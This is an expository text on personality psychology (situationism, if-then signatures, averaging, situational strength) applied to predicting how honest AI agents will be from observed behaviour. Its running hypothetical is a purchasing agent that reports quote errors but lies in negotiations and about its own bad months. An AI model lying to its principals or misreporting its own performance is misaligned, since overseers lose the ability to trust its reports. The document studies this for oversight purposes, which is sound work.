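$$\ln \frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{dishonest})} = h_i + c_s$$

Here *hᵢ* is the value agent *i* places on honesty itself, and *cₛ* is the net value of everything else in situation *s* that favours honesty, such as the money saved by correcting an error or the risk of an audit. *cₛ* is negative when these other considerations favour lying overall. An observer who has seen only one situation knows the sum of the two terms but not the value of either.

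The purchasing agent reports nine errors in ten, so its sum is 2.2. The observer in the first section attributed all 2.2 to honesty and predicted that the agent would be honest 77% of the time in a negotiation where a bluff was worth 1. A situationist would guess that most of the 2.2 belongs to the task. If the savings and the audits account for 2.0, honesty is worth only 0.2, and the agent will be honest in 31% of such negotiations. The observer would then have mistaken the job's incentives for honesty, even though the reward function fitted the quotes perfectly.

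Doris's rule for attributing traits would have given some reason for caution. *Character and Consistency* bases trait attributions on behaviour that departs from what most people do in a situation, especially one that makes the behaviour difficult. If nearly everyone is talkative at a party, for example, a guest's talkativeness there is poor evidence of extraversion. Suppose the average purchasing agent reports 88% of errors, which corresponds to a sum of about 2.0. This agent, at 90%, is then only 0.2 above the average.

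The comparison can't show whether the shared 2.0 comes from the incentives or from all the agents valuing honesty highly. Doris accepts that everyone in a population could in principle have the same trait. To find out, the observer would have to watch the agents when honesty is against their interests, and a month of quotes may not include such a case.

If traits are local, the problem is worse, because an agent's honesty, *hᵢ*, would change with the situation. Even a careful estimate of *hᵢ* from quotes would not give the value that applies in negotiation. The best forecast would then come from watching other agents negotiate.

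Low consistency in behaviour doesn't settle whether people's values are inconsistent too. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Doris denies that people's behaviour is consistent but doesn't deny that their goals and values are. The purchasing agent may therefore care about honesty to the same small degree in everything it does, and an observer who puts that degree at 2.2 instead of 0.2 will still mispredict its behaviour in the negotiation.

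## The view that what is stable is an if-then pattern

If a purchasing agent is honest about quotes but lies in half its negotiations every month, its honesty isn't consistent across situations, but anyone who knows the pattern can predict its behaviour fairly well. Mischel and Shoda (1995) argue in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* that such patterns, or if-then signatures, are a basic part of personality, and that psychologists had been treating them as noise and averaging them out.

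Mischel and Philip Peake found a hint of such signatures in a study of 63 students at Carleton College, published in 1982. Observers repeatedly recorded how conscientious the students were in places such as the classroom, the dormitory and the library. Students who were more conscientious than most in one type of situation were often less so in another, much as earlier studies had found. But within a single type of situation, their behaviour was stable over time. Mischel reasoned that the differences in a person's behaviour between types of situation should therefore be stable too.

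### Five situations at a summer camp

In a study published in 1994, Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright looked for these patterns at a six-week residential summer camp that treated children for behaviour problems, particularly aggression and poor self-control. The children were aged 7 to 13, and observers watched each of them for 167 hours on average.

Earlier researchers had usually defined situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or an arithmetic test. The camp researchers wanted situations that meant something to the children, so they first asked children and staff to describe others at the camp and noted the conditions they mentioned, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The most prominent distinctions were whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it was with an adult or another child. The researchers used these distinctions to choose five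 situations: another child teased, provoked or threatened the child; an adult warned the child; an adult gave the child time out from the group's activity; another child approached the child in a friendly way; or an adult praised the child.

The researchers counted how often each child responded to each of five situations with verbal aggression. They then expressed each result as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for all the children in that situation. This adjusted for the fact that nearly everyone is more aggressive when teased than when praised. The five scores made up the child's verbal aggression profile. The researchers computed each profile twice, from two separate sets of occasions, and correlated the two versions. If children differed only in how aggressive they were in general, the ups and downs left in each profile would be noise, and these correlations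 would average zero.

One boy or girl, whom the researchers call Child 9, was more than two standard deviations above average in verbal aggression after a warning from an adult, but below average when another child made a friendly approach. The two versions of this profile correlated at 0.89. Child 28 was most aggressive in response to friendly approaches and not especially so after warnings, with a correlation of 0.49. The averages for the whole group were lower:

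| Behaviour | Profile stability, all five situations | Profile stability, three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Physical aggression | not computed | 0.32 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Prosocial talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The two lowest figures in the right-hand column, for whining and prosocial talk, were not statistically significant. There is no figure for physical aggression across all five situations because only one child all summer was physically aggressive when praised.

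The right-hand column helps to rule out a simple explanation of the left-hand one, that some children react unusually badly to unpleasant encounters and unusually well to pleasant ones. Even among three kinds of unpleasant encounter, children had stable patterns of aggression and compliance. But the stabilities are moderate at best, and the children had behaviour problems. They also spent the six weeks with the same people, so a child who responded angrily to friendly approaches may have disliked the particular children who approached.

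### From a situation to an act

Mischel and Shoda explain signatures with a model called the cognitive-affective personality system. It has five kinds of mental unit: ways of categorizing people and events, expectations and beliefs, feelings, goals and values, and skills and plans. People differ in which units come to mind easily and in how the units connect.

Suppose another pupil spills milk on a boy in a school cafeteria. The boy has to interpret features of the situation such as the spill, the onlookers and the other pupil's expression, and he may decide that the pupil is teasing him. That interpretation could activate anger, an expectation that people will laugh at him and a goal of not looking weak. The anger may also make him search for more signs of mockery, which strengthens the interpretation. Together these reactions activate a plan, such as shoving the other pupil, and the shove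 changes the situation for both boys. A boy who was good at jokes might have made one instead. Another boy with the same goal of not looking weak might interpret the spill as an accident and reach for a napkin.

In this model the connections stay much the same from one situation to the next, while the units that are active change. Values are therefore only one cause of a signature, and differences in how people see situations are another. *Assessing Persons, Situations and Behavior* (Sherman, 2011) found that extraverts are more likely than introverts to think they are the centre of attention, and that narcissists more often see a situation as a chance to show off.

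Behaviour that looks contradictory can also come from a single goal. Mischel and Shoda describe people who are highly sensitive to rejection. If a partner pays attention to someone else, they may conclude that the partner doesn't love them and become angry and controlling. Yet they can be more caring and romantic than most people when courting someone who has not yet committed to them, or when they are about to lose a partner. Mischel and Shoda ask whether both kinds of behaviour might serve the same goal. If that goal is to avoid abandonment, an observer who saw only the courtship would be seriously mistaken to infer that they value kindness highly.

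Mischel and Shoda also simulated 100 people in 15 situations to check that a system like this could produce signatures. The simulated people differed only in the connections between their units and in how strongly features of situations activated those units. The average stability of their patterns was 0.66, but that figure depends on how much noise the researchers added. Some simulated people also showed more of the behaviour on average than others, although the program contained no unit for a general disposition. The stable averages that Fleeson found in real people could therefore arise without such a disposition.

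### How much belongs to the agent, and how much to the pairing

Statisticians can separate an agent's general tendency from its signature by splitting each observation into parts:

$$x_{ijk} = m + s_j + a_i + g_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

Here *x* is the behaviour of agent *i* in situation *j* on occasion *k*, and *m* is the average over all agents and situations. *sⱼ* is how far the situation raises or lowers everyone's behaviour, and *aᵢ* is how far the agent is above or below average in general. The agent-by-situation term, *gᵢⱼ*, is how far this agent's behaviour in this situation departs from the sum of *m*, *sⱼ* and *aᵢ*. The remainder, *e*, is noise, which changes from one occasion to the next.

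*Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* (Lakey, 2016) gives the formula for the agent-by-situation term: the agent's score in the situation, minus the agent's average, minus the situation's average, plus the overall average. In the invented table of five purchasing agents, agent A told the whole truth 95% of the time about quotes in March, 55% in negotiation and 75% about its own performance, an average of 75%. All five agents averaged 85% for their own performance and about 72% over the three tasks. Agent A's term for its own performance is therefore 75 − 75 − 85 + 72, or −13. This means it was 13 points less honest about its own performance than we would expect from its general honesty and the task.

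Suppose we remove the situation averages from a large set of such records and find that 15% of the remaining variance belongs to the agent's general tendency, 45% to its departures from that tendency in particular situations (the agent-by-situation term), and 40% to noise. When the same situation recurs, only the noise changes, so the correlation between the two occasions is 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.60. Two different situations share only the general tendency, so the correlation between them is 0.15, assuming that an agent's departures in the two are unrelated. By the conversion used earlier, the more honest of two agents would be the more honest again about 70% of the time in the same situation, but only 55% of the time in a different one.

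If an observer fitted rewards to how these agents handle quotes, the rewards would predict how they handle new quotes each month about as well as the noise allowed. They would still predict behaviour in other situations badly, because three-quarters of the stable differences they captured (45 points out of 60) are specific to quotes. More months of quotes would reduce the noise but wouldn't show which part of an agent's honesty is general.

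Lakey reviews studies that measured these shares in people. In some of them, the "situations" are other people, because a funeral or a group task can be very different depending on who is there.

| What researchers measured | Person | Person-by-situation | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety in described situations, 22 samples | 8% | 17% | 7% |
| Five broad traits, Dutch students | about 20% | about 20% | about 12% |
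| Anxiety with different members of a therapy or training group | 15% | 37% | 3% |
| How supportive other people seem | 27% | 62% | 7% |
| Score in a team video game with different teammates | 63% | 35% | none |

The person-by-situation share is at least as large as the person share in every row except the last. The shares for anxiety in groups are close to those in the invented example. But these percentages can't all be taken as evidence of stable signatures, because the person-by-situation share includes chance variation unless researchers measure the same person in the same situation more than once. Using self-reports can also change the shares. When the video-game players rated their own performance, 74% of the variance depended on the pairing of player and teammate and 23% on the player, almost the reverse of the split in their scores.

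The scores also suggest that skill carries over better than most other things in the table. Someone who plays well with one teammate will usually play well with another. These figures give little support for expecting an agent's values to carry over as reliably as its competence.

### A reward that depends on how the agent reads the situation

The situationist version of the softmax rule gave each agent one value for honesty and each situation one value for everything else. On the if-then view, what stays the same is the agent's response to particular features:

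$$\ln \frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{dishonest})} = \sum_k w_{ik}\, f_{ik}(s)$$

The term *fᵢₖ(s)* is 1 if agent *i* takes situation *s* to have feature *k*, and 0 if it does not. The weight *wᵢₖ* is how far that feature moves the agent towards honesty, and a negative weight moves it towards lying. (A weighted sum leaves out the feedback in Mischel and Shoda's network, such as anger that prompts a search for more insults.)

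Suppose two features of a situation determine the log-odds that the purchasing agent reports honestly. Starting from 0, the log-odds rise by 2.2 if a false figure would cost the manufacturer money and fall by 3 if the truth would make the agent look bad. An ordinary error in a quote has only the first feature, so the agent reports it 90% of the time. A report on a bad month has both, so the log-odds are −0.8 and the agent reports honestly 31% of the time.

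These two weights also predict behaviour in tasks nobody has observed. If the manufacturer asks the agent to review another agent's performance, and an error in the review would cost money, it should be honest 90% of the time, although the task looks much more like self-assessment than like checking quotes. If a quote repeats a double charge that the agent itself approved last month, it should report the error only 31% of the time, although checking quotes is the task in which it seemed so honest. How far behaviour transfers between situations should depend on the features they share, whatever the tasks are called.

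The features have to be those the agent responds to. If it has no record of approving the earlier charge, it won't see the error as its own and will probably report it. Two observers who inferred the same weights could therefore make opposite predictions if they disagreed about what the agent knew or noticed.

This brings the if-then view close to Allport's view that a trait makes certain situations equivalent for the person who has it. The weights in the example are the same in every task, so the agent has a broad and lasting reward function, but it doesn't correspond to the word "honesty". The if-then view denies that observers can choose a familiar trait word, measure that trait in one task and expect the same amount of it everywhere.

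### Similar situations, similar behaviour

If behaviour carries over between situations that share features, a person should behave most consistently across the situations they see as most alike. Sherman, Nave and Funder (2010) tested this with 202 undergraduates in *Situational similarity and personality predict behavioral consistency*. On four occasions over four weeks, each student wrote a description of a situation from the previous day, then rated its psychological features and their own behaviour in it. Independent judges also rated the situations from the descriptions.

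The more similar two situations were, the more consistently a student behaved in them, and the student's own view of their similarity predicted consistency especially well. This fits the idea that people respond to situations as they interpret them. The method may also partly explain the result, because the same students rated both the situations and their own behaviour. Someone who remembered a dinner and a seminar as equally relaxed may have remembered behaving in a relaxed way at both. The judges' ratings are less susceptible to this problem, but they also depended on what the students had written.

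Sherman and colleagues also found that each student's four situations resembled one another more than they resembled other students' situations. Some of the consistency we see in people's daily lives must therefore come from the narrow range of situations they enter. A manufacturer that moves its agent from quotes to negotiation removes that source of consistency.

### How well signatures replicate

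Recent studies have measured signatures in many more people than the camp study did, usually by asking them about their lives several times a day. In *Individual differences in contingencies between situation characteristics and personality states*, Kuper, Breil and colleagues (2022) combined five studies with 952 participants and 32,052 reports. For each person, they estimated how strongly behaviour and feelings changed with features of the situation, such as how much thinking it required. One person might become much more sociable when a situation offered rewards, while another might hardly change.

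People differed substantially in these links. The average reliability of the differences was 0.47, so slightly less than half of the measured variation between people was real and the rest was error. Their stability over a short period was 0.43. (Neither number is comparable with the 0.47 for verbal aggression at the camp, which describes the shape of each child's profile.) Signatures do recur, but they are a weak basis for predicting one person's behaviour. The links were also only weakly related to people's average behaviour and trait questionnaire scores, so neither would be a good substitute for measuring the links directly.

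Another weakness is that earlier work on these links relied almost entirely on a single method, often self-report, according to *Individual Differences in Situational Contingencies as Personality Variables*, the German research foundation DFG's description of a project Kuper began in 2024. The camp study is valuable partly because observers recorded what the children did.

### Are some people more consistent than others?

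In 1974 Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen proposed another explanation for the low correlations. A trait such as friendliness might shape some people's behaviour but not others', and the correlation across the whole group would then be low even if some people were consistent. They predicted that if researchers first asked people how consistent they were, correlations would be high among those who said they were consistent.

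Bem and Allen found some evidence that people who consider themselves consistent behave more consistently across situations, but later evidence from Carleton students did not support this. Students who considered themselves consistently conscientious were not significantly more consistent across situations than those who didn't. When Mischel and Shoda reanalysed the same data, they found that the stability of students' if-then patterns averaged nearly 0.5 among those who thought themselves consistent and close to zero among the others. People who call themselves consistent may mean that they reliably behave in their own particular way. This interpretation is plausible, but it rests on a reanalysis of data from 63 students.

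In *Consistent Across Situations*, Xi (2023) notes that direct replications of Bem and Allen's study have failed. Xi's own study, which followed people intensively over time, still found that some people were more consistent across situations than others. People who were more consistent in one situation tended to be more consistent in another for behaviour related to extraversion and neuroticism, but not for behaviour related to agreeableness or conscientiousness. Honesty is more closely related to those last two traits, so an agent that is consistently honest about quotes may not be consistently honest in negotiation, even if it is just as honest there on average.

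Older evidence is a little more encouraging. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, collected reports on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions in the lives of 42 people. Someone whose responses changed little between two situations was also likely to show little change between two others. If this held for software agents, one that was as honest in negotiation as it was about quotes would be more likely to stay that honest in an untried third task than one whose honesty had dropped. But the reports were mainly about feelings, and high consistency was unusual for any single response.

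Sherman and colleagues found that the more consistent students described themselves as calm, conservative and ethically consistent, even after allowing for how similar their situations were. In *People Are Inconsistent*, from the W. W. Norton textbook, Funder links consistency to maturity and mental health. How people see their situations also seems to matter. *Personality Consistency and Situational Influences on Behavior*, which surveyed employees repeatedly at work, found that people whose personality varied less between surveys were also more consistent in going beyond their formal duties, partly because they perceived their situations more consistently.

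### Can a pattern with enough conditions fit anything?

An if-then pattern can describe any record of behaviour if it includes enough conditions. If the purchasing agent lies to one supplier and not to another, an observer can add the supplier to the list of conditions, and if it then lies on a Tuesday, the observer can add the day. In the equation above, a separate feature for every situation would let the weights fit every past choice, but the equation could not predict a choice in a new situation. Funder's complaint that narrow traits merely repeat the observation applies fully here.

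Mischel's answer is to look for the "active ingredients" of situations, meaning features that affect behaviour and occur in many settings. Another child's teasing, for example, can happen during woodworking, in a playground or at a family meal. If teasing is what makes a particular child aggressive, an observer who has seen the child only at woodworking can predict that the child will also be aggressive when teased in the playground. The description then applies to settings the observer has not seen, and can be tested there.

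The camp researchers partly did this. They derived their five situations from a preliminary study, so they could not invent conditions afterwards to suit each child, and they chose kinds of encounter that came up in many of the camp's activities. However, both halves of the comparison used the same five kinds of encounter, so the correlations show that signatures recur, but not whether they could have been used to predict a child's behaviour in a sixth.

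People's signatures have proved difficult to predict from other knowledge about them. Kuper, von Garrel and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Four Types of Person × Situation Interactions*, showed 1,440 people standardized pictures or first-person videos of situations and asked how they would respond. Person-by-situation interactions accounted for a large share of the variation in responses, and people differed considerably in how they reacted to particular features. But combinations of a known trait with a known feature, such as extraversion with sociability of the setting, explained very little of these differences. Lakey complains that researchers keep finding large person-by-situation effects but then make no progress in explaining them or using them to predict behaviour.

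For now, an observer who wants to know an agent's signature has to measure it in that agent. The proper test is to predict in advance how the agent will behave in a situation that was not part of the measurement. For the purchasing agent, the observer could write down the 31% as the prediction and then put the agent's own earlier mistake into a series of quotes. If the agent reported the mistake nearly every time, the observer would have been wrong to infer an aversion to looking bad, even if that aversion explained the monthly reports well.

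## Predicting an average and predicting a single act

A manufacturer may want to know how honest its purchasing agent will be on average over the coming year, or whether the agent will tell the truth in one particular negotiation. A record of the agent's past behaviour can predict the first well and the second poorly. Defenders of traits have mostly pointed to averages and their critics to single acts, so the two sides could report very different correlations and both be correct.

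### Epstein's daily records

In 1979, Seymour Epstein published four studies in support of the argument that variation in single acts cancels out. The studies treated each act like one question in an exam. Krahé describes the results in *Personality and Social Psychology*.

In the first study, people recorded their emotions every day for a month. For six pleasant emotions, such as happiness and calm, ratings on the first day correlated with ratings on the second at 0.36 on average. Epstein then averaged each person's ratings over the odd-numbered days and over the even-numbered days, and the two averages correlated at 0.88. By the conversion used earlier, a person who was happier than another on the first day would also be happier on the second about 62% of the time. That figure rises to 84% when the comparison is between their averages over the odd days and over the even days.

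The other studies measured more than people's reports of their feelings. In one, a peer recorded each participant's impulsive and sociable behaviour for 14 days. In another, Epstein collected 12 days of measures that ranged from heart rate to borrowing a pencil from the tutor. In both, stability generally rose with the number of days. In the fourth study, behaviour averaged over 14 days correlated substantially with standard personality questionnaires. Mischel's ceiling of 0.30 had come from this kind of comparison.

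Averaging worked better for some people than for others. When Epstein calculated the stability of pleasant emotions for each person separately, the figures ranged from 0.13 to 0.95.

*How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* reports a gap like the one Fleeson found. For experiences related to openness, two random moments from each person's record would correlate at roughly 0.54, while averages from successive weeks correlated at 0.93.

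The main objection to Epstein's studies is that they averaged over days more than over kinds of situation. Someone who has the same job and the same family all month meets much the same situations on odd days as on even ones. A correlation of 0.88 then shows that the person's ordinary month is stable, and leaves open how they would behave in a new job. An agent that is honest about every quote and in half its negotiations would pass this test almost perfectly. (Researchers have since applied Epstein's test to AI agents, a subject for "Whether AI models behave alike across tasks".)

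Epstein did not claim that averages make single acts predictable. Krahé reports that Epstein defined a trait as a general tendency over a sufficient sample of situations, which a person need not show every time, even in the same situation. Epstein also thought behaviour was "often so highly situationally specific" that researchers who ignore this will get results they can't replicate.

### The exchange over the Carleton students

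Mischel and Peake made the objection in 1982 with their data on the 63 Carleton students. Undergraduates at the college had suggested which behaviours counted as conscientious and where to observe them. Mischel and Peake had repeated records of each behaviour, so they could average a student's behaviour over many occasions of one kind and see whether that average predicted the student's behaviour in other settings.

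Averaging made the behaviour significantly more stable over time, but not comparably more consistent across situations. Mischel and Peake concluded that Epstein had shown that behaviour is stable over time, which they didn't dispute, but not that it is consistent across situations. They also objected that averaging over situations removes if-then patterns. Mischel later gave the example of two people with the same average aggression, one aggressive only towards people he has power over and the other only towards people with power over him.

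Epstein replied in *The stability of confusion* (1983). James Conley (1984) and Sampo Paunonen and Douglas Jackson (1985) then reanalysed the Carleton data and found substantially more consistency than Mischel and Peake had. According to Krahé, the reanalyses suggest that averaging can raise consistency as well as stability if researchers use appropriate procedures.

A numerical example shows how both sides could be right. The invented split in "The view that what is stable is an if-then pattern" assigns 15 points of variance to general tendency, 45 to situation-specific departures and 40 to noise. With that split, single acts correlate at 0.60 within a situation and 0.15 between situations. Averaging ten occasions in each situation cuts the noise from 40 points to 4. This raises the correlation within a situation to 0.60/0.64, or 0.94, but the correlation between two situations only to 0.15/0.64,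 or 0.23. Averaging more occasions cannot raise the correlation between situations past 0.25. Mischel and Peake reported this pattern.

Averaging over situations has a different effect, because an agent's departures in different situations also tend to cancel out. If the observer averages one act from each of ten situations and compares the result with the same kind of average from ten other situations, the correlation is 0.64. Someone could quote that number as evidence that the agents had broad dispositions, or the 0.23 as a reason to doubt it.

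### The arithmetic of averaging

To see where the 0.64 comes from, give each act a score with a variance of 1, and suppose that any two acts in different situations correlate at *r*. An observer averages *k* acts, one from each of *k* situations. The variance of that average is

$$\frac{k + k(k-1)r}{k^2} = \frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

because the sum contains *k* acts with a variance of 1 and *k(k − 1)* pairings of different acts, each with a covariance of *r*. The covariance between this average and the average of *k* acts from other situations is simply *r*. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the two averages:

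$$r_{\text{average, average}} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With *r* = 0.36 and 14 or 15 days in each half of the month, it gives a correlation of 0.89, almost exactly what Epstein found.

To predict one new act, the observer still has the steadier average on one side of the comparison, but the other side is a single act with its full variance of 1. The correlation is then

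$$r_{\text{average, act}} = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)r}}$$

As *k* grows, the first formula approaches 1 and the second approaches √*r*, which is about 0.39 for *r* = 0.15. At that limit the observer knows the agent's general tendency perfectly, but 85% of the variance in the new act comes from other sources.

Some of that 85% is noise, which the manufacturer may not care about. If it wants to know how honest the agent will usually be in a new task, it can compare the prediction with the agent's average over many occasions of that task. Under the 15/45/40 split, the limit rises to √(0.15/0.60), or 0.50.

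| Kinds of situation observed, once each | Correlation with the average of as many other kinds | Correlation with one act in a new situation | Correlation with the long-run average in a new situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Suppose the manufacturer has watched two purchasing agents in ten kinds of task and one was more honest on average. That agent has about a 72% chance of being the more honest over ten other kinds of task, but only a 60% chance in a single act of a new kind. Watching the agents in a hundred kinds of task would raise the chance for a single act to 62%. The manufacturer can therefore judge which agent is more honest in general much better than it can predict which will be more honest on a particular occasion.

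Observing different kinds of task also helps more than observing many acts of the same kind. An observer who watched only quotes for years would know an agent's honesty about quotes exactly, but that would correlate with a single act in a new situation at only 0.15/√0.60, or 0.19. The average of one act from each of two kinds of task would correlate slightly more strongly, at 0.20.

These limits apply only to predictions from an average, and they assume that every pair of situations is equally related. The Spearman–Brown formula doesn't identify which features of a task an agent responds to, but an observer who knew them could in principle predict some of the 45 points that averaging discards, and so do better than 0.39.

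### Averages and single moments in daily life

Diener and Larsen's study allows a comparison in real life. For six weeks, students wore watches with alarms that went off at two random times a day. Each time, they recorded how they felt and what they were doing. On average, each student reported on 28 moments of work and 28 of recreation. The table gives correlations between work and recreation, corrected for unreliable measurement.

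| Self-rating | Averages | Single moments, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Pleasant feelings | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Physical activity | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Productivity | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Sociability | 0.01 | 0.00 |

People's average level of pleasant feelings at work predicted their average during recreation well, but their average sociability at work did not predict their sociability during recreation at all, even when 28 moments were averaged in each setting. Averaging can reveal a tendency shared across situations only where one exists.

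The single-moment figures are probably too low. Diener and Larsen obtained them by running the Spearman–Brown formula backwards, which assumes that more moments would have removed every disagreement between the averages. But if someone is always gloomier at work than at recreation, collecting more moments won't change that. Within each situation, averages of pleasant feelings from odd and even days correlated at 0.91, which implies a correlation of about 0.4 between two single moments. Multiplying this by the 0.77 correlation between situations gives about 0.3 for a moment at work and a moment of recreation, not 0.11. The same calculation for physical activity gives about 0.17. Both are still far below the correlations between averages.

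Diener and Larsen also found that self-ratings that were more stable over time tended to be more consistent across situations, with a correlation of 0.81 over 32 ratings. This counts against a sharp division between stability and consistency, but the correlation compares types of response and doesn't show which people are steady.

Their paper warns anyone comparing studies that a correlation may be large only because many observations went into it. Ratings by people who know someone well often look consistent across situations, but the raters have already averaged over everything they remember. In one study of delinquents, independent ratings of angry and defiant behaviour in different settings correlated at 0.52. G. J. Dudycha measured punctuality from single acts in 1936 and found little consistency between settings.

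### Averaging over different kinds of act

Debbie Moskowitz came closer than Epstein to testing whether an average predicts kinds of behaviour that were not included in it. In her 1982 study, observers spent eight weeks recording five kinds of dominant behaviour in children, such as giving commands, and five kinds of dependent behaviour, such as seeking help. For dominance, the average of four behaviours predicted the fifth better than any one of them did alone. The dependent behaviours were only weakly related to one another, even after averaging. An observer would have had to check to learn that dominance was a broad tendency in these children and dependency was not.

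Thomas Monson and colleagues raised a different doubt in the same year. A set of many acts is more likely than a single act to include at least one that a trait predicts well, and that one act may produce the set's whole correlation with the trait. They showed that once a set contained one predictable behaviour, adding more did not raise the correlation. A test of honesty may therefore predict an agent's yearly average only because it predicts how the agent handles quotes. The manufacturer would want to see the result for each kind of task before relying on the test for negotiations.

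### Acts that almost never happen

Averages are even less useful for predicting acts that are rare and harmful. Suppose an observer gives the purchasing agent 300 chances to lie about a quote and it never does. If its true rate of lying is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no lies is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the observer can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same upper limit.

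A lying rate of one per cent may still be too high, because an agent that handles 500 quotes a month would lie about five of them. To lower the bound to one lie in 10,000, the observer would need about 30,000 trials without a lie.

Only real opportunities count as trials. Krahé notes that people may never act bravely because they rarely meet a situation that calls for courage. If lying could have gained the agent anything in only 30 of the 300 quotes, the bound for such quotes is nearly 10%.

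The bound also applies only to the situation that produced the record. An agent that never lies about quotes but lies in half its negotiations would pass all 300 trials. Those trials put no bound on how often it lies in negotiation, unless the observer has separate grounds for thinking that the two tasks share the features that lead the agent to lie.

Spreading the 300 trials over ten kinds of task, with 30 in each, would be better. If the agent never lied, the observer could still conclude that its average rate of lying over the ten was at most about 1%, although the limit for any one kind would rise to nearly 10%. The observer could also infer something about other tasks if the ten were a random sample of the agent's possible work. Even then, up to 26% of all kinds of task could be ones in which the agent lies often enough for 30 trials to reveal it, because a sample of ten would still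 miss all of those kinds one time in twenty.

### Why a ranking does not give a rate

Correlations don't help with this problem, because they leave out each situation's average and spread. In the first section's table of five agents, the ranking stayed the same when honesty fell by 40 points. A ranking is enough for an employer choosing between candidates, but an employer deciding whether to let any of them negotiate needs to know how often they will lie.

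To turn a ranking into a rate, the observer has to put back the average and the spread for the new task:

$$\text{predicted rate} = \text{average in new task} + r \times \text{spread in new task} \times z$$

Here *z* is how many standard deviations the agent's record is above the average agent's. Suppose an agent is two standard deviations above average over ten kinds of task. The table gives 0.40 for predicting its long-run behaviour in a new kind of task. If the average agent is honest in 60% of negotiations, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the prediction for this agent is 68%. If the average is 95% and the standard deviation is 2 points, the prediction is about 97%.

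The agent's record and the correlation are the same in both cases. Nearly all of the difference comes from how honest other agents are in negotiation, which can't be learned by watching this agent do other work. The first prediction is also rough, since about a third of agents with such a record would be more than nine points away from 68%. A manufacturer with only one agent, and no data on how others negotiate, would learn more about the rate from 30 trial negotiations.

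## What a task can reveal about values

A manufacturer would learn little from thirty trial negotiations about how much its purchasing agent values honesty if a lawyer checked every message before it went out, because almost any agent would tell the truth under those conditions. Personality psychologists and computer scientists who study reward inference have separately concluded that some tasks reveal very little about values, however long an observer watches.

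### Strong and weak situations

The lawyer makes the negotiation a strong situation. A situation is strong to the extent that its cues and incentives push everyone towards the same behaviour. At a red traffic light nearly every driver stops, so an observer can't tell cautious drivers from reckless ones. At a yellow light some drivers brake and others accelerate, so the observer learns something about how cautious they are.

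Mischel developed the idea of a strong situation in the 1970s. He described it as one that leads people to interpret events the same way and expect the same response to be appropriate. It also gives them enough reason to respond that way, and they have the skill to do so. Mischel expected personality to matter most when a situation is ambiguous and people don't know which behaviour it calls for.

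Meyer, Dalal and Hermida (2010) divided situational strength at work into four components. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2017), in *Situational Strength Cues from Social Sources at Work*, describe all four, though their survey covered only two. The right-hand column applies all four to the purchasing agent.

| Component | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | How easy the cues are to find and understand | The instructions tell the agent to report every error |
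| Consistency | How well the cues agree | The manager and the finance department both want errors reported |
| Constraints | How far outside forces limit the agent's choices | The software blocks payment until the totals match |
| Consequences | How much depends on what the agent does | An auditor penalises each missed error |

If the idea is right, personality should predict behaviour better in weak situations than in strong ones. Meyer and colleagues tested this in 2009 by combining earlier studies of conscientiousness and job performance. The link was weaker in occupations with strong situations, such as operating nuclear equipment, than in those with weak situations, such as writing poetry. Judge and Zapata (2015) found that all five standard personality traits predicted performance less well where the work was structured and left little room for decisions.

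Cooper and Withey objected in 2009 that psychologists had hardly tested the idea that personality predicts behaviour less well in strong situations, yet treated it as established. Several later studies support it. In 17 manufacturing organizations, conscientiousness had a weaker link with safe behaviour where the safety climate was strong. In another study, conscientious and agreeable employees were more likely to help beyond their formal duties, but this tendency was weaker among those who saw their jobs as strong situations. But Maaß and Ziegler reported in 2017 that the strength of situational cues did not change how strongly narcissism predicted self-promotion.

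The evidence is better than it was in 2009, but much of it compares different people in different jobs. Poets and nuclear technicians differ in other ways besides the strength of their situations, such as how their performance is judged. These studies are therefore better evidence for the general idea than for what would happen if the same person moved from a weak situation to a strong one.

An observer who reads only a company's written policies could also easily misjudge how strong the situation is for its staff. Alaybek and colleagues surveyed 363 full-time employees twice, two weeks apart. Cues from top management affected how strong the employees thought their situation was, but did so through cues from coworkers and immediate supervisors.

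### How much one choice reveals

The softmax rule shows why a strong situation hides differences between agents. As before, β is 1 and the agent chooses between honesty and dishonesty, so the log-odds of honesty equal the agent's own weight on honesty plus the outside push. Suppose one agent puts a weight of 0 on honesty and another a weight of 2, and the observer knows the size of the push.

| Outside push | Honest acts, weight 0 | Honest acts, weight 2 | Information at weight 0 | Information at weight 2 |
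|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 towards honesty | 99.8% | 99.97% | 0.0025 | 0.0003 |
| None | 50% | 88% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2 towards lying | 12% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 6 towards lying | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.0025 | 0.018 |

The two agents behave very differently with no outside push. When there is a push of 6 towards honesty, both nearly always tell the truth, even though one does not value honesty at all.

The last two columns give the Fisher information, which measures how much a single choice reveals about the weight. For a choice between two options it is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of an honest act. Near a weight of 0, the strong push towards honesty cuts the information per choice to about a hundredth of its value in the weak situation. Estimating such a weight with a standard error of 0.2 therefore takes 100 choices in the weak situation and about 10,000 in the strong one.

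Perfect records are therefore easy to overrate. Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to have a weight of 0 or 2. If the agent then makes 100 honest choices in a row under the push of 6, the probability that its weight is 2 rises only from 50% to 55%. Ten honest choices in a row with no push would raise that probability to 99.7%.

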